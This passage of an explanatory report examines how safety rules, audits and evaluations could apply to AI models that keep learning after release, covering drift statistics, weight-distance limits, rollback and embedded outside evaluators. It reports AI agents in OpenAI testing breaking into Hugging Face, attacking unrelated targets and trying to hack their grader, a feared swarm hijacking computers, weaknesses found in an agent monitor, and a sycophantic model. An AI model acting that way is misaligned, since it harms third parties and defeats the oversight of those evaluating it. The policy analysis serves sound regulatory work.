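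| Anthropic's 2024 policy | A new assessment in July, if a week of updates counts as a week of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 framework | New tests around April, July and October |
| Annual audit | One examination, after 52 updates |

None of these rules would have required a full test of every version. Europe's continuous duty comes closest, but the Commission leaves the developer to work out what "continuously" means for a model that changes each week.

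Whether a change counts as substantial also depends on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison. Suppose the January model carries out 1% of harmful requests and each weekly batch adds 0.1 percentage points. No single week's change would seem substantial, but by the audit, 52 batches later, the rate is 6.2%.

### Patel's argument for waiting

In August 2026 Patel used this mismatch to argue against writing safety rules into law now. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that many proposals require checks after training and before deployment, to make sure that a model won't help with cyberattacks or start improving itself. If the base model changes every day after millions of sessions of work, there is no point between training and deployment at which to run those checks. He added that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone in five or ten, so a law passed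 now could entrench an outdated and possibly counterproductive way of dealing with the dangers. If governments want to evaluate developers anyway, he suggested risk inspections every month or quarter.

He thinks safety research also neglects models that keep learning. Almost all current techniques aim to make fixed weights behave well, and he knows of little work on keeping a model honest through constant updates. He compares the task to bringing up children, who learn new things and sometimes fall for a crazy ideology. Parents can only hope that they have passed on enough common sense. If he is right, legislators could not yet write a good technical standard for such models, because researchers don't have one.

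But a legislature could require quarterly inspections today. They would work for frozen models too, since an inspector could look at whatever the developer had released or begun to use since the last visit. Patel's reasons are therefore much stronger against a single check before release than against regulation in general. Quarterly inspections would also cover only 4 of the 53 versions in the example, and about one version in 440 at the five-hour pace of Cursor's Composer.

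A bad rule is more likely to last if it is hard to change. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations without new legislation, and it has promised to review its guidelines as the technology develops. Changing a number in an American statute usually requires another vote by the legislature.

### Rules without a release date

Anthropic's proposal for a US federal law, from earlier in 2026, attaches most of the duties to companies. As The Decoder describes it, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The duties would apply whether or not a company had just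 released anything, and Anthropic suggests reviewing the thresholds every year.

A rule can also cover how a company trains its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators continuing access so they can help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". He wasn't responding to Patel, but evaluators who can examine how a company turns a week's work into an update don't need to wait for a finished model.

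The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that a model can do harm before it is released. A check before release can't prevent harm that the model does during the check. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Amodei's account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

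This arguably supports Patel, who doubts that the moment before deployment matters much. But it also makes waiting riskier. Amodei, who heads a company that would help to shape the rules, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, though this is a guess.

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei extends the idea in his second essay on the subject. He wants the law to require a risk assessment when a company starts to train a new frontier model and when it starts to use one internally, as well as at release. Authorities could stop the training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

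Even so, another of his principles assumes a finished model. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days from the end of training. A model that learns every week never finishes training, so either the 14 days would restart with each batch and never run out, or somebody would have to decide which batches restart the wait. And if such a model learned from the work of Anthropic's own researchers, using it for AI research would itself improve it. The rule would need a different trigger, such as a set gain in ability over a fixed earlier version.

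Zvi Mowshowitz supports risk reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but can't see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. This problem is worse for a model that learns on the job, because the company would also decide how often to check it and what to compare.

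### What the remedies would cost

The obvious remedy is to test each update before it spreads. This is possible on rung 3, where each round of retraining produces a separate version. The tests would have to be quick, and they would often miss small changes. To tell whether a harmful behaviour has risen from a rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$, a developer needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

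trials of each version. The 6.2 corresponds to an 80% chance of catching a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the example, the step from 1% to 1.1% in the first week would take nearly 130,000 trials of each version. After five weeks the rate is 1.5%, and about 6,100 trials would reveal the difference from January.

It makes sense to keep the January model frozen and compare every later version with it. Storage is cheap. At 16 bits per weight, a model of 70 billion weights takes 140 GB, so all 53 versions would fit in about 7.4 TB. Deciding which differences are faults is harder. A model that has learned that the dental practice now opens on Wednesdays should answer differently from the January one, and each month there would be more intended differences to separate from the faults. The developer would also need to keep the test questions out of the work the model learns from.

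A developer could also cap how far the weights move from their tested values $\theta_0$, by accepting update $K$ only if

$$\lVert \theta_K - \theta_0 \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where the left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of weights and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. This is easy to compute, but distance doesn't show whether a change helps or harms, and Fan's self-editing models produced edits of both kinds. A limit on how far the model's answers may move, on a fixed set of questions, would be more informative, though only about those questions. Both kinds of limit also hold back learning, much as Wang's model lost some of its new skill in mathematics when the team moved its weights partway back. Limits of this kind are still mainly a laboratory technique.

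Companies already roll models back to earlier versions. OpenAI did this with the sycophantic GPT-4o and lost only a few days of changes. If a fault entered a learning model in week 10 and nobody noticed until week 30, rolling back would discard 20 weeks of learning, unless the developer had kept the data and could retrain without the bad batch. Some clients won't let developers keep their data. Logs of what went into each update would help the developer find the bad batch, but they would also contain a lot of clients' private information. Rolling back also wouldn't undo what the model did in those 20 weeks, and the restored version could read any notes the faulty one had written.

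Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI laboratories. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect things like customer data and some details of model design. OpenAI has agreed to "at least some form of embedded evaluators", as Mowshowitz puts it. He thinks that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

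People with inside access can find problems that tests on a released model can't. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. A monitoring system like that stays in use as the model changes, so a flaw in it matters for every version.

Staff numbers are the main limit. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. If six people each worked 230 days a year on nothing else, they would have about 26 working days in total for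 each weekly update, just under 4 for each daily one, and less than one for each update at Cursor's pace. Long before updates came that often, they would have to stop examining individual versions and check the procedure that produces them, including what data it accepts, which tests it runs and who can halt it.
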